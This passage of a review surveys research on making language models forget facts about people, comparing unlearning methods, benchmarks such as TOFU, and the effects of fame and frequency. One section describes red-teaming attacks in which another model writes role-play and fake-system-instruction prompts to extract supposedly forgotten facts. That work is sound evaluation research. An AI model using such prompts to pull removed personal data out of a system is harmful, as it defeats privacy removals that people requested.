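| with projection | 0.571 | 0.571 | 0.544 | 0.498 | 0.485 |
| NPO | 0.706 | 0.730 | 0.677 | 0.630 | 0.603 |
| with projection | 0.689 | 0.659 | 0.641 | 0.619 | 0.605 |
| SimNPO | 0.724 | 0.671 | 0.655 | 0.626 | 0.620 |
| with projection | 0.726 | 0.721 | 0.724 | 0.719 | 0.720 |

Gradient ascent's utility score collapsed at the fourth request but recovered to 0.366 after the fifth. The method had clearly become unstable, though it may not have destroyed everything the model knew. Utility is a harmonic mean of four measures, so a single very low value can drag it down. If three of them were 0.6 and the fourth 0.001, utility would be 0.004.

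Projection helped gradient ascent most, but SimNPO with projection had the highest final utility, staying at about 0.72 throughout. Its final ROUGE score on all 20 removed people was 0.15, compared with 0.13 without projection and 0.72 for the original model. NPO ended with the same utility with or without projection, but it forgot more with projection.

Most of the scores are higher than the original model's because the retain set consists of the same questions about the 180 people that the researchers used to measure utility. Since the model was partly trained on the test questions, these results can't show how much neighbour knowledge it would have lost on questions it hadn't trained on. The experiment also used only one random selection of people.

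Projection can handle only a limited number of requests. Each request may reserve up to 256 directions per layer, and many layers in Llama 3.2 3B have only 3,072. If every request used its full allowance, no directions in those layers would be left to change after the twelfth. A smaller allowance would postpone this but protect earlier removals less.

### What the newest methods cost

The methods of 2026 don't clearly beat NPO's 2024 results on neighbour knowledge. This table compares them with Jin and colleagues' result for NPO on Phi-3:

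| Method | Model | Target: points lost | Neighbours: points lost | Retain cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO, Jin and colleagues, 2024 | Phi-3 Mini | 28.0 | 7.0 | 0.25 |
| Weighted reward, Zaradoukas and colleagues, July 2026 | Phi-3 Mini | 24.6 | 8.5 | 0.35 |
| Memory graph and gradient ascent, *From Anchors to Supervision*, April 2026 | Llama 2 7B | 14.1 | 5.1 | 0.36 |
| Memory graph and NPO, *From Anchors to Supervision*, April 2026 | Llama 2 7B | 34.8 | 28.6 | 0.82 |

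The people, models and settings differ, so a gap of 0.1 means little. But nothing here suggests that two years of work have made forgetting much more selective.

In Zaradoukas and colleagues' table, TruthfulQA falls by about 0.02, TriviaQA rises by about 0.03, and the entropy score changes far more, although they write that none of their rewards moved any ability score by more than 0.014. The TruthfulQA and TriviaQA shifts are small enough that their broader conclusion about general ability is reasonable. Their method mainly harmed neighbour knowledge, where the fill-in-the-blank score fell from 60.4 to 47.3.

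In *SHRED*, Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026) try to avoid side effects without a retain set. Their method lowers the probability of only the least predictable tokens in a text, which tend to be names, dates and other specifics, and trains the model to keep its original predictions for the rest. On Llama 3 8B, it reduced the target score from 80.1 to 27.7, while a composite of the five ability tests fell from 63.5 to 56.5. NPO with a retain set kept the composite at 60.5 but left the target score at 50.6. Gradient ascent reduced the target score to 8.1 and the composite to 24.5.

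In Hu and colleagues' RWKU results, an older entropy-based method called CEU did better than *SHRED* on both measures, with a target score of 26.5 and a composite of 58.2. They nevertheless say that *SHRED* sets a new best trade-off on every benchmark they tried. CEU used a retain set, so *SHRED* may still be the better choice for a developer without one. The composite leaves out neighbour knowledge and could hide a large loss on one test. If all five tests count equally, a 7-point drop in the composite could mean a loss of 7 points on each test or 35 on TriviaQA alone.

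Some ability scores are not a fair test. *GONE* (2026) builds its retain set for RWKU entirely from 3,000 questions in the benchmark's own ability tests. A model that trains on such questions during unlearning should do well on them afterwards, whatever else it has lost.

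## Are real people harder to forget than invented ones?

Real people seem harder to forget than invented ones, but many published results on unlearning come from invented people, such as TOFU's 200 authors. Three research groups have compared the two directly, and all concluded that facts taught by fine-tuning are more fragile than facts from pretraining. However, the groups measured different things, and their real and invented people differed in several other ways that could explain the results.

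### What an invented person makes possible

TOFU's 20 questions and answers about an invented author contain everything a model could have learned about them. Nobody can write such a list for King, and a model that tries leaves out a good deal. For an invented author, the experimenter can also train a reference model in one short run, by fine-tuning a fresh copy of the original model on only the other authors. A reference model for King would require pretraining a new model on a corpus without him.

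The reference model is a hard standard to meet. As *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) points out, the same procedure generated all of TOFU's invented authors from the same list of attributes, such as birthplace, genre and awards. An unlearning method must therefore distinguish the authors it should remove from those it should keep by little more than their names and details.

TOFU's main score, forget quality, measures how closely the unlearned model matches the reference. For each question $q$, the experimenter takes a reworded correct answer $\tilde{a}$ and several wrong answers $\hat{a}_i$ in the same style. With five wrong answers, the truth ratio is

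$$R = \frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} P(\hat{a}_i \mid q)^{1/|\hat{a}_i|}}{P(\tilde{a} \mid q)^{1/|\tilde{a}|}}$$

where $|a|$ is the number of tokens in an answer, so that long answers aren't at a disadvantage. If the correct answer scores 0.6 and the wrong ones average 0.15, the ratio is 0.25. A model that has never heard of the author would often have a ratio nearer to 1, but it could be well above or below that, because some wrong answers are simply more plausible than the true one. There is no single correct value to aim for, which is why the reference model is necessary.

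The experimenter calculates the ratio for every question on both models and compares the two collections with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. Let $F(r)$ be the share of questions with a ratio of at most $r$. The test finds the largest gap between the two models:

$$D = \max_r \left| F_{\text{unlearned}}(r) - F_{\text{reference}}(r) \right|$$

Forget quality is the p-value of this gap, which is the probability of a gap at least this large if both collections came from the same distribution. Liu and colleagues count a value above 0.05 as successful unlearning.

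A value above 0.05 means only that the test found no clear difference, and with few questions it often won't find one. Under the test's standard formula, the value falls below 0.05 only when the gap reaches about 0.45 with 20 questions, 0.3 with 40 or 0.1 with 400. Ma and colleagues, who removed one author at a time, had only 20 questions for each test. Their Phi-1.5 model had an average forget quality of 0.0655 before any unlearning, so it would already have passed.

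The number of questions also complicates comparisons between small and large forget sets. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) tested in-context unlearning, which puts a false answer about the target into the prompt without changing the model's parameters. Its forget quality was 0.405 for two authors (40 questions) and 0.006 for 20 authors (400 questions), and they conclude that the method breaks down as the forget set grows. But if the test used all the questions, those values correspond to gaps from the reference model of about 0.20 and 0.12. In that case, the match was closer for 20 authors, but the larger test was better at detecting the remaining mismatch.

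Despite these problems, a reference model can reveal things that questions about a celebrity would not. For example, Liu and colleagues used one to examine why averaging over 20 substitute names matches a retrained model less well than using a single name. Averaging spreads probability evenly over the true fact and its alternatives, while a retrained model's predictions are more uneven and often favour one wrong guess. Nobody could have made this comparison for King without a model retrained to exclude him.

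### When one invented author takes the others along

Ma and colleagues made the earliest of the three comparisons, using the base version of Llama 2 7B. ChatGPT wrote questions about celebrities from Wikipedia, and the researchers kept the questions that the model answered correctly, which gave them 20 celebrities with 20 questions each. They also fine-tuned the model on TOFU and chose 20 of its invented authors. They removed one person at a time, using that person's own questions as the forget set, and averaged the results for each of five methods.

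Their main finding is that the effect on people the model should have remembered differed between celebrities and invented authors. When they removed a celebrity, knowledge of other celebrities changed in much the same way as other knowledge under all five methods. But when they removed an invented author, three of the methods damaged knowledge of the other invented authors more than knowledge from pretraining.

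Ma and colleagues show this comparison only in charts, but they print figures for a similar experiment with invented authors on the chat version of the model. These are ROUGE-L recall scores out of 100 after the removal of one author:

| Method | Removed author | Other invented authors | Real authors | World facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 97.9 | 98.4 | 93.3 | 88.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 23.2 | 64.4 | 87.9 | 86.0 |
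| Gradient ascent with training on a retain set | 37.2 | 81.6 | 90.7 | 89.2 |
| Gradient ascent with a penalty for changed predictions on a retain set | 11.1 | 44.3 | 77.9 | 86.0 |
| DPO with refusals and a retain set | 1.5 | 8.0 | 77.7 | 89.8 |
| NPO with a retain set | 29.7 | 73.0 | 90.0 | 87.7 |

Training the model with DPO to refuse 20 questions about one invented author made it refuse nearly all questions about the other invented authors too. It still answered questions about world facts as well as before.

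Ma and colleagues conclude that knowledge from fine-tuning is more fragile. The retain set could instead explain part of the difference, because it came from TriviaQA and so helped to preserve facts from pretraining but not facts about the other invented authors. It can't explain all of it, because plain gradient ascent uses no retain set and still lowered scores on the other invented authors by 34 points, compared with 5 for real authors. The uniform style of TOFU's questions may also matter, since a model that learns to refuse questions about one author could easily start refusing others that look almost the same.

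These results suggest that tests on invented people exaggerate one side effect of unlearning, the harm to what a model knows about similar people. They don't show that the celebrities' own facts were harder to remove. Tests on invented people can also miss another side effect, the loss of facts closely related to the target. Liu and colleagues note that TOFU doesn't test for this. Its invented authors have no equivalent of Jack Nicholson, whose film role the model should still know after unlearning the target.

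### Twenty celebrities and a broken model

In *PULSE*, Kawakami, Egashira and colleagues (2025) found a far larger difference using LLaVA-1.5-13B, which accepts both pictures and text. They fine-tuned it on 100 invented people, each with a picture of a face and ten questions, then removed 50 of them at once. For the real people, they selected 45 celebrities whom the model already knew well from an initial set of 153, and removed 20. They used gradient ascent, gradient ascent with a penalty for moving away from the original predictions, and NPO.

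All three methods lowered accuracy on the targets, whether real or invented, but unlearning the real people did far more damage to the model's general skills. On MMBench, which tests skills such as recognising objects and understanding charts, the model lost at most about 10% of its original score after unlearning the invented people, but more than 90% after unlearning the celebrities. After that much damage, its failure to answer questions about the celebrities is only weak evidence that it had forgotten them.

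Kawakami and colleagues suggest that pretraining links a person to many other things, which makes it hard to remove only that person. This may be right, but the two experiments also differed in how many people they removed and possibly in how they trained the model. The paper mentions LoRA for the invented people but not for the celebrities. If the researchers trained all of the model's parameters on the celebrities, that alone could explain much of the extra damage.

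Such choices can matter a lot, as another of their experiments shows. Gradient ascent lowered the MMBench score from 75.1 to 71.1 when it could adjust both the language model and the part that connects it to the image encoder, but to 48.8 when it could adjust only the language model.

Removing invented people could also ruin the model. When Kawakami and colleagues removed the 50 invented targets in five successive groups of ten, the model had almost no general ability left after the fifth group. It lost at most a tenth of that ability when they removed all 50 together. How a developer carries out the removals can therefore matter as much as whether the targets are real.

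### A closer match

Chew and colleagues matched the two kinds of target more carefully in their GEMMU benchmark. They paired real people with invented people from an earlier dataset, and real landmarks with invented ones such as Scarlet Whispers Abbey. (At least one landmark is not entirely invented, since Sydney has a real apartment building called Opal Tower.) Qwen3-VL-8B and LLaVA-1.5-7B learned about the 40 invented people and 40 invented landmarks through fine-tuning. The researchers then made the models unlearn real and invented targets with identical settings, and tracked accuracy on questions with pictures over eight epochs, or passes through the training data.

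With NPO, accuracy on the invented targets collapsed within the first epoch on both models, while it declined much more slowly on the real ones. Chew and colleagues had chosen each method's settings using only real targets, so more favourable tuning doesn't explain why the models forgot the invented ones faster.

However, NPO is an odd basis for the comparison because it ranked last of the nine methods tested on real concepts, on both models. On Qwen, it lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions with pictures by 20 points for the real targets and by 21 points for real concepts that the model should have kept. The slow decline for real targets was therefore mostly general damage to the model.

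When Chew and colleagues averaged the results over eight methods, invented targets were still forgotten faster, but the gap was smaller. They attribute the smaller gap to some methods causing hardly any forgetting and others making the model collapse, either of which would hide a difference. That is plausible, but it also means the average can't show how many of the methods remove invented targets faster.

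A strong enough method could still suppress most of the models' correct answers about real targets. Gradient ascent with ordinary training on a retain set lowered LLaVA's multiple-choice accuracy on them from 74.9 to 4.3 with pictures and from 79.9 to zero in text. But accuracy on the real concepts the model was meant to retain also fell, from 72.3 to 48.5 with pictures. As in the *PULSE* experiments, the difficulty was removing real targets without losing a lot of other knowledge.

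Two features of the GEMMU comparison may make invented targets seem easier to forget than they are. The curves cover only questions with pictures, and a method can break the link between a picture and the facts without removing the facts. The researchers also used LoRA for both fine-tuning and unlearning, so the unlearning may only have had to cancel a small, recent change. They acknowledge that training all of a model's parameters might give different results.

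Deeb and Roger also found that, with two of their three unlearning methods, retraining recovered far less when the facts were random birth years learned in fine-tuning than when they came from pretraining. This suggests that unlearning removes fine-tuned facts more thoroughly, as well as faster. But this is only one set of invented facts, and random birth years are unusually isolated. Facts about an author's life and books would be more closely connected.

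### Must forgetting a real person cost something?

Chew and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument for the difference. Let $\theta_0$ be the weights of the pretrained model, $s_{\text{target}}(\theta)$ a score for its knowledge of the target and $s_{\text{heldout}}(\theta)$ a score for other knowledge that it should keep. Forgetting succeeds when $s_{\text{target}}$ falls to a threshold $\tau$. The drop in $s_{\text{heldout}}$ from its value at $\theta_0$ measures how much of the other knowledge is lost.

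For an invented person, the cost can be zero. Fine-tuning changed the weights from $\theta_0$ to $\theta_0 + \Delta$, so a developer can subtract $\Delta$ and get back a model that never knew the person. For a real person, $\theta_0$ already contains the knowledge, and the target score has to fall by $\gamma = s_{\text{target}}(\theta_0) - \tau$. The proof that this must cost something rests on three assumptions about models in the neighbourhood of $\theta_0$:

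- **Limited sensitivity:** The target score changes by at most $K$ for each unit of distance that the weights move. Lowering it by $\gamma$ therefore requires a move of at least $\gamma/K$.
- **Little room for improvement:** At $\theta_0$, a small change to the weights can raise the other score by at most $\varepsilon_0$ per unit of distance. In other words, pretraining has already brought the other knowledge close to its best level.
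- **A quadratic penalty:** A move of length $d$ in any direction leaves the other score at least $\mu d^2/2$ lower than a straight-line estimate from $\theta_0$ would predict.

Together, these assumptions put the cost of a move of length $d$ at no less than $\mu d^2/2 - \varepsilon_0 d$. The penalty grows with the square of the distance and the possible gain grows only in proportion to it, so the penalty wins if the move is long enough. The proof adds the condition $\varepsilon_0 < \mu\gamma/(2K)$ to guarantee that it is. Putting in the shortest move that achieves forgetting, $d = \gamma/K$, gives the smallest possible cost, which the condition keeps above zero:

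$$C_{\min} = \frac{\mu\gamma^2}{2K^2} - \frac{\varepsilon_0\gamma}{K}$$

With the made-up values $\gamma = 0.5$, $K = 1$, $\mu = 0.4$ and $\varepsilon_0 = 0.02$, the weights have to move by at least 0.5. The penalty is $0.4 \times 0.25 / 2 = 0.05$ and the largest possible gain is $0.02 \times 0.5 = 0.01$, so the score on other facts drops by at least 0.04. The condition holds because 0.02 is less than 0.1. If the scores are average log-likelihoods, correct answers about the target become about 39% less likely and other correct answers at least 4% less likely. Doubling the required forgetting to $\gamma = 1$ raises the minimum drop to 0.18, four and a half times as much.

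The result for invented people shows that a model can forget them without losing what it knew before fine-tuning, by returning to its earlier weights $\theta_0$, but not that any unlearning method will find those weights. Gradient ascent follows the direction that most quickly makes the forget set less likely, and this needn't lead back to $\theta_0$. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, it lowered the model's score on the other invented authors by 34 points. Returning to $\theta_0$ would also erase everything else the model learned in fine-tuning. In TOFU, that includes all the authors the model is supposed to remember, so a model returned to $\theta_0$ would fail the benchmark.

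The result for real people depends mainly on the quadratic penalty, which Chew and colleagues call a strong assumption. It requires every change to the weights to harm other knowledge, which is close to assuming the conclusion. A model with billions of parameters may well have directions in which its other knowledge hardly changes, and methods such as *RepSelect* try to find them. If even one such direction near $\theta_0$ also lowers the target score, the assumption fails and the proof no longer applies. Chew and colleagues don't report estimates of $K$, $\mu$ or $\varepsilon_0$ for an actual model, so the minimum harm to other knowledge is also unknown.

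The proof also measures what unlearning sacrifices from different starting points, using a model never trained on text about the person if they are invented and one already trained on it if they are real. For King, the equivalent of the invented person's starting point would be a model pretrained without text about him, and a developer who had one could switch to it with no sacrifice in the same sense. Part of the asymmetry is therefore practical, because a laboratory can keep the weights from before a fine-tuning run, but nobody has a version of the model from before it was trained on text about King.

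### Invented people are not easy either

In their main experiment, Gupta and colleagues, from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, removed two of TOFU's authors from Llama 3.2 3B. They then had another model, Llama 3.1 8B, write prompts to draw out the answers to the 40 questions about these authors. It used eight styles, such as role play and appeals to authority, and rewrote prompts that failed. A judge model scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how much of the reference answer it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a successful attack. The table gives the percentage of successful attacks for three of the styles and the average for all eight:

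| Method | Forget quality | Direct question | Fake system instruction | Multiple choice | Average of all eight styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | – | – | – | – | 87.5 |
| NPO | 0.919 | 77.5 | 87.5 | 47.5 | 72.8 |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 80.0 | 85.0 | 50.0 | 74.7 |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 80.0 | 90.0 | 45.0 | 75.3 |
| RMU | 0.765 | 82.5 | 87.5 | 70.0 | 84.3 |

SimNPO's forget quality is almost perfect, but three quarters of the attacks on it succeeded. Microsoft Research's blog post *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (30 November 2026) concludes from this that information can look forgotten without being hard to recover.

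The attack rates probably overstate how much the models still knew. In the example that Gupta and colleagues print, a prompt recovers the fact that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which anyone could guess from his name. TOFU's reference answers also tend to repeat the question, so the wrong answer "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Cairo, Egypt" would share six of its reference's nine words. The judge may well give credit for such overlap, because its scores had a 0.92 correlation with ROUGE-L. When a person checked ten of the replies, the judge was wrong about three, and in two of those it had counted a plausible but false answer as a leak.

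A reference model that had never seen the two authors could have shown how much of this was guesswork, and such a model is easy to make when the people are invented. Gupta and colleagues used one to calculate forget quality, but they compared the attack results only with the model before unlearning. This is a serious gap, because the attacks worked about 80% of the time even with direct questions. If the reference model also scored close to 80%, the attacks would have recovered very little. If it scored far lower, forget quality had missed a lot of knowledge, which is possible because it measures the probabilities of prepared answers, not what the model writes.

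Translating the questions recovered much less. Gupta and colleagues asked the models the 40 questions in seven languages, without any attack, and only 3% of the replies shared enough words with the reference to count as leaks. The rate was 10% in German and exactly zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. If the references were in English, a correct reply in another script would also have scored close to zero, so these figures are only weakly reassuring.

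Ma and colleagues provide firmer evidence that facts about invented people can survive unlearning. After DPO with refusals, the chat model almost never gave the right answers about the removed author, and its forget quality was 0.298, well above the threshold. But when they compared the probabilities of a correct answer and five wrong ones, the correct answer was the most probable for 51.5% of the questions. That figure was 65.5% before unlearning and 22.5% after plain gradient ascent, which is close to the 17% expected from random guessing. The DPO-trained model had learned to refuse but had kept much of the knowledge, as models do with celebrities after the same kind of training.

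### What else differs

Real and invented people differ in how a model learns about them, and any of these differences could explain the results. The most obvious difference is repetition. A model is trained on the best-known facts about King thousands of times in pretraining, but on facts about an invented author only a few times in fine-tuning.

Facts about a real person are also connected to many other facts. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* reports that related facts can substantially weaken unlearning, even when the model holds them with low confidence, because someone can infer the removed fact from them. King's novels are connected to films, actors, publishers and places in Maine. Nothing outside an invented author's own 20 questions is connected to that author's books, so there are fewer facts from which to infer a removed one and fewer other facts that unlearning could damage.

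The format in which a model learns the facts also differs. TOFU teaches facts as questions and answers, and most experimenters then unlearn and test them in the same form. A model learns about King from reviews, interviews, lists and forum arguments, so unlearning with one kind of question may leave it able to recall the facts when prompted in other ways. Feng, Xu and colleagues found in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that results vary considerably from one test task to another.

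In Gupta and colleagues' experiment, multiple choice was the least successful of the eight styles against every method. In Chew and colleagues' tests on real targets, refusal training did not lower Qwen's multiple-choice score in text at all. The difference could mean that invented facts are harder to reach through an unfamiliar format. But the experiments also used different models and scoring, and a reply of "B" gives a judge little to compare with a full-sentence reference.

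### Training a model on nothing but invented facts

Controlling the whole of pretraining would let an experimenter vary these factors one at a time. Iofinova and Alistarh (2026) provide the tools for this in *Behemoth*. They train small models of 31 million parameters from scratch on artificial facts, each made up of a subject, a relationship and an object, as in "Mary works at Acme". The words are artificial too, and subjects, relationships and objects each have a separate set of tokens. The simplest version has 120,000 subjects with six facts each, and the model sees every fact 460 times. Training one such model to about 95% accuracy takes 24 hours on a single graphics processor.

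They built this partly because of the weakness in TOFU. They argue that facts a model learns in a late round of fine-tuning may be stored differently from facts it learns early in training, but their experiments don't test this directly. The experiments also remove a relationship for every subject, such as everyone's employer, by training the model to give the same answer each time, and none of them makes the model forget a particular person.

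Even so, the results show that entanglement can make removal incomplete without fame or natural language being involved. In one dataset, the value of one relationship determined the value of another. When Iofinova and Alistarh removed the first by training all of the model's parameters, the second survived almost untouched, so anyone could still use it to work out the first. LoRA removed more of the second relationship, and the effect depended on which layers they trained.

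Another dataset contained chains of facts, such as "Mary works at Acme," "Acme is in Springfield," and "Mary lives in Springfield." Making the model forget where people worked did not affect its recall of where they lived. The model seems to have stored this information separately, although it could have derived it from the other two facts.

Unlearning damaged other knowledge even in the simplest dataset, where the facts were independent of one another. After the model unlearned one relationship, accuracy on the remaining facts fell from about 95% to between 70% and 80%. Iofinova and Alistarh found this surprising, since the model could have kept every fact and changed only its answers to one kind of question. Entanglement between the facts can't explain the damage, so facts can evidently interfere with each other just by sharing parameters, especially in a model that is nearly full.

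The same tools could support a much cleaner comparison than any of those on real people. One model would learn about a made-up person from the start of pretraining, and another would learn the same facts in a final round of fine-tuning, with the same number of repetitions, links to other facts and sentence patterns. If the second model forgot the person more easily, the difference would be due to timing. Further runs could vary the repetitions, links and sentence patterns one at a time. Since each model takes a day to train, the experimenter could also train a reference model for every run. Nobody has yet answered this question for a small model, and the answer might not hold for a model hundreds of times larger, trained on ordinary text.

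## Does fame make a person harder to forget?

Researchers test unlearning on celebrities, but most people who ask for removal are probably not famous. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) cites a 2019 study of requests to remove web addresses from Google's search results. Google received an average of 47,000 requests a month, 84% of them from private individuals. If requests to AI developers follow a similar pattern, the typical one will come from someone like a dentist whose name appears on a few local web pages. Experiments on Stephen King are useful for handling her request only if their results predict how unlearning would affect facts about her.

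Facts about her are much rarer in the training text than facts about King. Several experiments have varied how common a fact is, and most suggest that common facts are harder to remove cleanly. But the evidence is patchier than the papers' abstracts imply, and none of the experiments removed facts about a private person.

### Invented people, some of them ten times as common

Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, ran the most controlled test. They generated biographies of 10,000 invented people, giving each a birthday, birth city, university, degree subject, employer and place of work, and wrote 60,000 questions about them. They then trained four small GPT-2-style models from scratch, with 20 to 210 million parameters. About a sixth of the people formed a high-count group, whose biographies appeared ten times as often in training as the others. Another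 sixth formed a low-count group.

The models trained on all the biographies, but on questions about only half of the people, and that half included no one from these two groups. The biographies stand in for pretraining text and the questions for later fine-tuning. By the end, the models could complete nearly all the biographies and answered about 80% of the questions about people in each group.

Krishnan and colleagues then removed one attribute at a time, such as the employer, by running an unlearning method on the question-answer pairs. They tested the model with questions and by having it complete sentences from the biographies. After gradient ascent on the smallest model, the score on questions fell below 20% for both the high-count and low-count groups, so questions alone would have shown no effect of frequency. But the model could still complete about 20 percentage points more of the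 high-count biographies than of the low-count ones.

SimNPO gave a similar result. After refusal training, though, the model could still complete at least 98% of the biographies in both groups. That fits the results on celebrities, where refusal training mostly stops a model from answering direct questions.

Larger models lost the ability to answer the questions but kept more of the biographies, so the gap between the two tests widened with size. The widening gap is worrying for a test that relies on questions, although the largest of these models is still tiny by current standards. The high-count group kept more than the low-count group at every size.

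Two features of the design limit how far the results apply to the dentist. The models went through the training data 100 times, so they saw even a low-count biography at least 100 times. The extra copies of the high-count biographies also used different sentences, so frequency and variety of wording increased together. Variety may matter in itself. *Hubble* (2025), which trained models on ordinary web text with synthetic biographies inserted, compared reworded copies with identical ones. When there were many copies, an attacker who knew only the name could recover more facts from the larger model if the copies were reworded. Facts about King appear more often and in more varied wording than facts about the dentist, so for her the distinction between frequency and variety may not matter much.

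### Real facts, counted in the training data

Krishnan and colleagues repeated the test with real facts on OLMo-7B, an open model whose training corpus, Dolma, is public. They counted how often the two halves of a fact, such as a country and its capital, appear within 200 tokens of each other. They then sorted the facts into low, medium and high groups:

| Type of fact | Median count, low group | Median count, high group | Example from the low group | Example from the high group |
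|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 4,897 | 1,749,344 | Aruba: Oranjestad | China: Beijing |
| Book authors | 124 | 21,362 | *The Ruby in the Smoke*: Philip Pullman | *Twilight*: Stephenie Meyer |
| General relations | 226 | 185,913 | *Pac-Man Pinball Advance*: Namco | Canada: North America |

They removed up to 100 facts from either the low-count or the high-count group and used the medium-count group as the retain set. Usable settings were hard to find, and the model collapsed more often than it forgot effectively. When the loss of general ability was similar, scores on reworded questions usually fell less for the high-count facts.

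In some runs the high-count scores fell a long way, but a second test still detected the knowledge. The researchers showed the model a question with its answer and compared the probabilities of "True" and "False" as the next word. In these runs, high-count facts scored at least 99%. The test seems to have used only correct pairs, so a model that tended to say "True" would have passed without knowing the facts. That tendency can't fully explain the result, because low-count facts scored lower on the same test.

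The experiment tested unlearning of single facts about countries, books and products, not of everything a model knows about a person. A model that can no longer name the author of *Twilight* may still give Stephenie Meyer's birthplace correctly. Even the low group includes well-known facts, such as Shakespeare's authorship of "The Tragedy of Othello, The Moor of Venice". That title appears with his name only 128 times because most people call the play *Othello*. The results therefore compare very common facts with fairly common ones, and we can learn little from them about a fact that appears on two or three pages.

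### Facts that stay and damage that spreads

*The Silence of the Facts* (Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues, July 2026) introduces UNLamb, a benchmark that ranks about 11,600 facts from PopQA by the monthly Wikipedia views of the subject's page. The subjects include films, countries and chemical elements as well as people. The researchers removed the most or least popular 5%, 10% or 15% of the facts from models and used the facts in between to measure damage to the models' other knowledge.

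Borisiuk and colleagues conclude that popular facts are more prone to two kinds of unlearning failure. In the first, the model keeps the fact. For example, Llama 3.1 8B still named Clarice Starling as the main character of *The Silence of the Lambs*. In the second, the damage spreads and the model's answers stop making sense, as when it gave the capital of France as "LaBaguette".

Google's Gemma 7B provides the clearest example of popular facts being hard to remove. When the researchers used gradient ascent to remove 10% of the facts, ROUGE-L recall fell from 0.46 to 0.25 on the rare ones, but only from 0.91 to 0.85 on the popular ones. Removing the rare facts also lowered recall on the facts in between from 0.50 to 0.40, whereas targeting the popular facts left it at 0.50. Training the model to forget the popular facts seems to have had little effect of any kind.

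Llama 3.1 8B behaved differently. The table again covers the removal of 10% of the facts. The retain cost, or damage per point of forgetting, is calculated here from the printed scores:

| Method | Facts removed | Recall on them, before and after | Recall on other facts, before and after | Retain cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Rare | 0.969 → 0.633 | 0.989 → 0.867 | 0.36 |
| Gradient ascent | Popular | 1.000 → 0.191 | 0.989 → 0.409 | 0.72 |
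| NPO | Rare | 0.969 → 0.763 | 0.989 → 0.936 | 0.26 |
| NPO | Popular | 1.000 → 0.411 | 0.989 → 0.831 | 0.27 |
| RMU | Rare | 0.969 → 0.726 | 0.989 → 0.622 | 1.51 |
| RMU | Popular | 1.000 → 0.882 | 0.989 → 0.596 | 3.33 |

Gradient ascent and NPO both suppressed popular facts much more than rare ones, so popular facts were not harder to suppress on this model. Gradient ascent did far more damage to other knowledge when it removed popular facts, even after adjusting for the greater forgetting. NPO did almost the same damage per point of forgetting for popular and rare facts, which suggests that the extra harm from removing popular facts depends a lot on the method.

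In Borisiuk and colleagues' experiments on Llama, with 15% of the facts removed at the lowest learning rate, gradient ascent halved recall on the popular facts, from 0.999 to 0.499, while recall on the rare ones fell only from 0.973 to 0.941. These results contradict their claim that popular facts consistently need more aggressive settings.

Popular facts did have closer ties to other facts about the same subject. After NPO, recall of those related facts fell from 1.000 to 0.773 for popular subjects and from 0.982 to 0.952 for rare ones. The researchers count this as damage, since they meant to remove only single facts. It would help someone trying to remove everything about King, because forgetting one fact about him would weaken the others. Each related set has only about 200 questions, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

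A larger problem is that the researchers fine-tuned every model on all 11,600 facts before removing any. On the 15% split, the original Llama 3.1 8B had a recall of only 0.051 on the rare facts and 0.536 on the popular ones. Fine-tuning raised these to 0.973 and 0.999, so it taught the model nearly all of the rare facts and almost half of the popular ones. UNLamb's comparison of rare and popular facts is therefore also partly a comparison of facts learned in fine-tuning and facts learned in pretraining, and that difference can affect forgetting by itself. The dentist can't learn from these results how easily a model would lose facts that it picked up from a few web pages in pretraining.

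### An earlier warning about side effects

Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2024), in *The Curse of Popularity*, had already linked popularity to collateral damage, but they defined popularity as an entity's number of links to other things. They trained small GPT-2-type models on facts about 200 made-up entities, written as three-word sentences. In one dataset, all the entities had a similar number of links, while in another, a few had very many and most had few, as in many real networks.

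To delete a fact, the researchers used ROME, a method for editing a single association. ROME finds a layer that matters for recalling the fact and slightly changes that layer's weights, so that the same prompt leads to a different answer, here a special entity that stood for "deleted". They then measured how much the model's accuracy fell across all the facts it had learned.

The fall correlated strongly with the number of links an entity had in the uneven dataset (0.75 to 0.99, depending on the model's depth), but only weakly in the even dataset (0.21 to 0.30). The weaker correlation is partly to be expected, because entities in the even dataset vary little in their number of links.

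The largest fall was 1.13 percentage points and the average was 0.09 or less, although the paper's title calls these side effects catastrophic. Removing King would take hundreds of deletions, so the total harm could be greater. The measure also includes other facts about the same entity. If an edit mainly disturbs those, a well-connected entity has more of them to lose, and losing them wouldn't bother someone who wants the whole entity removed. The experiment measures side effects and doesn't test whether popular facts are harder to delete.

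### When rare details leave a stronger trace

In *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2024) argue instead that unusual data is at greater privacy risk after unlearning. One of their datasets consists of emails from the energy company Enron, in which Houston's area code, 713, appears 135,307 times and Allentown's, 484, only once. They took a random set of emails containing phone numbers and made a second version that was identical except that every area code was 484. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B on each version and then tried to remove the emails.

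They measured what remained with membership inference. An attack's AUC is the chance that it ranks a random training email above a random unseen one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Their leakage score compares the unlearned model with one retrained without the emails:

$$\text{leakage} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{unlearned}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}$$

Before any unlearning, GPT-2's leakage under the simplest attack was 0.190 for the original emails and 0.283 for those with the rare area code, which is 49% higher. After gradient ascent, the figures were 0.089 and 0.140, a difference of 57%. Across most methods, attacks and datasets, leakage after unlearning was at least 20% higher with the rare detail. But in the GPT-2 example, gradient ascent removed about half of the leakage in both cases. The rare area code made the emails easier to recognise from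 the start, and there is little sign here that it made them harder to unlearn.

This result is compatible with the frequency experiments because it concerns how rare a detail is, rather than how rarely a person is mentioned. Even a celebrity can have a rare area code. The result suggests the dentist shouldn't assume she is safe because few pages mention her, since an unusual detail on one of them may leave a stronger trace in the model than an ordinary one.

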